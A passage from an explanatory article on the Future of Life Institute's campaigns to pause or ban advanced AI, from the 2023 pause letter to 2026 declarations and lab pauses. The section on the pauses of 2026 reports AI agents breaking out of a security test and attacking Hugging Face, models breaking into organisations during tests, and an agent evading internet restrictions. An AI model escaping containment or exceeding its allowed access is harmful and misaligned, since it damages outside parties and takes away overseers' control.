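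In the United States, senators discussed the letter at the May hearing where Altman and Marcus testified. Altman told them the letter's framing was wrong and that developers should instead have to meet safety standards before training a model. Marcus partly credited the letter for governments' attention to AI. He was pleased with a bipartisan proposal for audits and licences by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which resembled his own testimony. FLI and Altman also wanted licences, so the proposal can't be traced to any one of them. Congress did not pass it.

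### FLI in Washington

Before 2023, FLI's lobbying was less visible in the United States than in Brussels. It commented on drafts of a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. The pause letter gave FLI a much larger audience, and FLI had a policy paper ready within three weeks. By September it was concentrating on three of its demands: that owners of large amounts of computing power register, that outsiders audit powerful systems, and that nobody release such a system without a licence, which would require proof that it was safe. Tegmark compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

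In October 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, invited Tegmark to one of a series of private forums on AI. The roughly twenty guests also included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks fears of AI are badly exaggerated. When Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024, their most specific recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research, and they did not propose a licensing system. The invitation was a sign of FLI's status, but FLI got little of what it wanted from the forums.

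FLI had no more success in California in 2024, when it supported SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

FLI has since put more effort into persuading voters. In March 2026 it began an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn (2026). FLI said it chose states where people were already feeling AI's economic impact. All five had Senate elections that November. The campaign cost more than FLI's marketing budget for all of 2025. American lobbying filings mainly cover contact with officials, so they are a poor guide to this kind of spending.

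The same month, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, according to FLI. This is one of the few cases in which an American government has given FLI a formal role, though the work is unrelated to giant training runs.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI called for a ban in its Statement on Superintelligence, which about 134,000 people have signed.

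The proposed ban on superintelligence could last longer than the 2023 pause, but it covers less. The pause could have ended after six months, whereas the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. In 2023 FLI wanted to stop every training run beyond GPT-4. The ban covers only superintelligence, so a company could train a model a thousand times larger than GPT-4 and say that it was not trying to build superintelligence.

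Because the ban is defined by ability, it is harder to enforce than a limit on training compute. Nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence, or whether compute alone would be enough. Enforcing the ban would require predicting what a system will be able to do, and in 2023 FLI had criticised the laboratories for building systems whose abilities they couldn't predict.

In March 2026 FLI organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of demands. It repeats the ban and adds rules about present-day products. Companies should test chatbots before release to see whether they make users more suicidal, and should not design them to be addictive. The declaration also says that executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused a catastrophe, and that AI should not have legal personhood. It rejects any system designed to improve itself autonomously, although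 the Asilomar principles had permitted such systems under strict controls.

The signatories have changed along with the demands. FLI's earlier conferences and letters relied mostly on researchers and technology executives. The declaration's supporters include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the American Federation of Teachers; and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration's website lists 908 prominent individuals and 313 organisations. FLI also invited faith leaders as well as technologists to a 2026 conference in New Orleans. Musk, whose name helped draw so much attention to the pause letter, did not sign the 2025 statement.

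These allies don't all want the same thing. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported only the "spirit" of the principles. It attached a statement asking for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and for workers to have a say in how companies develop AI. These measures would not prevent superintelligence, but the Future of Life Institute needs votes in Congress, and unions may be more useful for that than physicists.

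Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed. Four months earlier he had announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft and promised that people would remain in control of what it built. Presumably he thinks his work is compatible with the ban. If the head of a superintelligence team can sign, the ban is either less strict than it sounds or open to very different readings.

### Did it help the cause?

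Before the letter, many people who worried about AI thought that asking companies to slow down was hopeless or would make enemies. Katja Grace, whose project had received one of FLI's first grants, complained in December 2022 that these people had hardly considered the idea. FLI made the request publicly, and governments did not dismiss it. Tallinn later said that FLI had wanted to see how people would respond, and called the results "mindblowing".

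Others thought FLI had damaged relations with the people who build AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and told Axios that the letter "hurts the cause", because the organisers would need developers' trust. Hoffman had a commercial reason to dislike a pause, since Inflection was training large models. But Marcus, who had signed the letter, also had mild regrets, as people had accused him of hyping AI and of wanting to ban all research on it. He was still glad the letter had opened the conversation.

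If the letter lost the wider cause any goodwill, the damage does not seem to have lasted, since the heads of the main laboratories signed the extinction statement only two months later. The letter may have done more harm to the reputation of the word "pause". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the 2026 letter by laboratory employees, praised its organisers for writing about "pacing" AI instead of pausing it, and for asking governments to prepare to slow development without asking them to do it yet. He thought this allowed people to sign even if they considered a slowdown premature. FLI's 2023 letter had asked for an immediate pause.

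### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The table compares the two companies' responses with what FLI had requested.

| | Who would stop | Reason | What would stop | For how long |
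|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Every laboratory | Fear of what bigger models might do | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic | Security failures during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
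| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Most work on its most capable models that involved tools | Until it had better safeguards |

The details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts, and the Press Trust of India reported the September one. Neither company cited FLI as a reason for pausing. They acted after something had gone wrong, whereas FLI had wanted laboratories to stop beforehand. They also decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart.

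FLI had argued that competition would prevent a laboratory from pausing alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did. This may be because the danger in 2026 was immediate and came from a company's own systems. If OpenAI expects its agents to attack somebody next week, it has good reason to stop them whatever Google does. That reasoning works less well for the sort of danger FLI had in mind, which was years away and might be caused by any of several companies.

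The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is closer to FLI's argument. It came out in late July and had 1,224 signatures within about a day. The signers said that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that such tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. FLI set much the same conditions in 2023.

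But the signatories gave a different reason for acting now. They said the companies believed they were close to automating AI research. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, pointed to its own recent study of AI systems that improve themselves. The Hugging Face attack had become public less than two weeks earlier and may have encouraged more people to sign. The text does not mention FLI. The idea that laboratories might need to slow down together is also older than the pause letter, since FLI had quoted a version of it from OpenAI.

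FLI has welcomed the new language but is not satisfied with it. When leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination that September, Aguirre (2026) replied in *Statement* that the situation was so urgent that it required practical solutions.

Some politicians now go further than the employees did. In November 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Her demands closely match those FLI made in 2023 and 2025, but the warnings she cited came from engineers and scientists at the AI companies.
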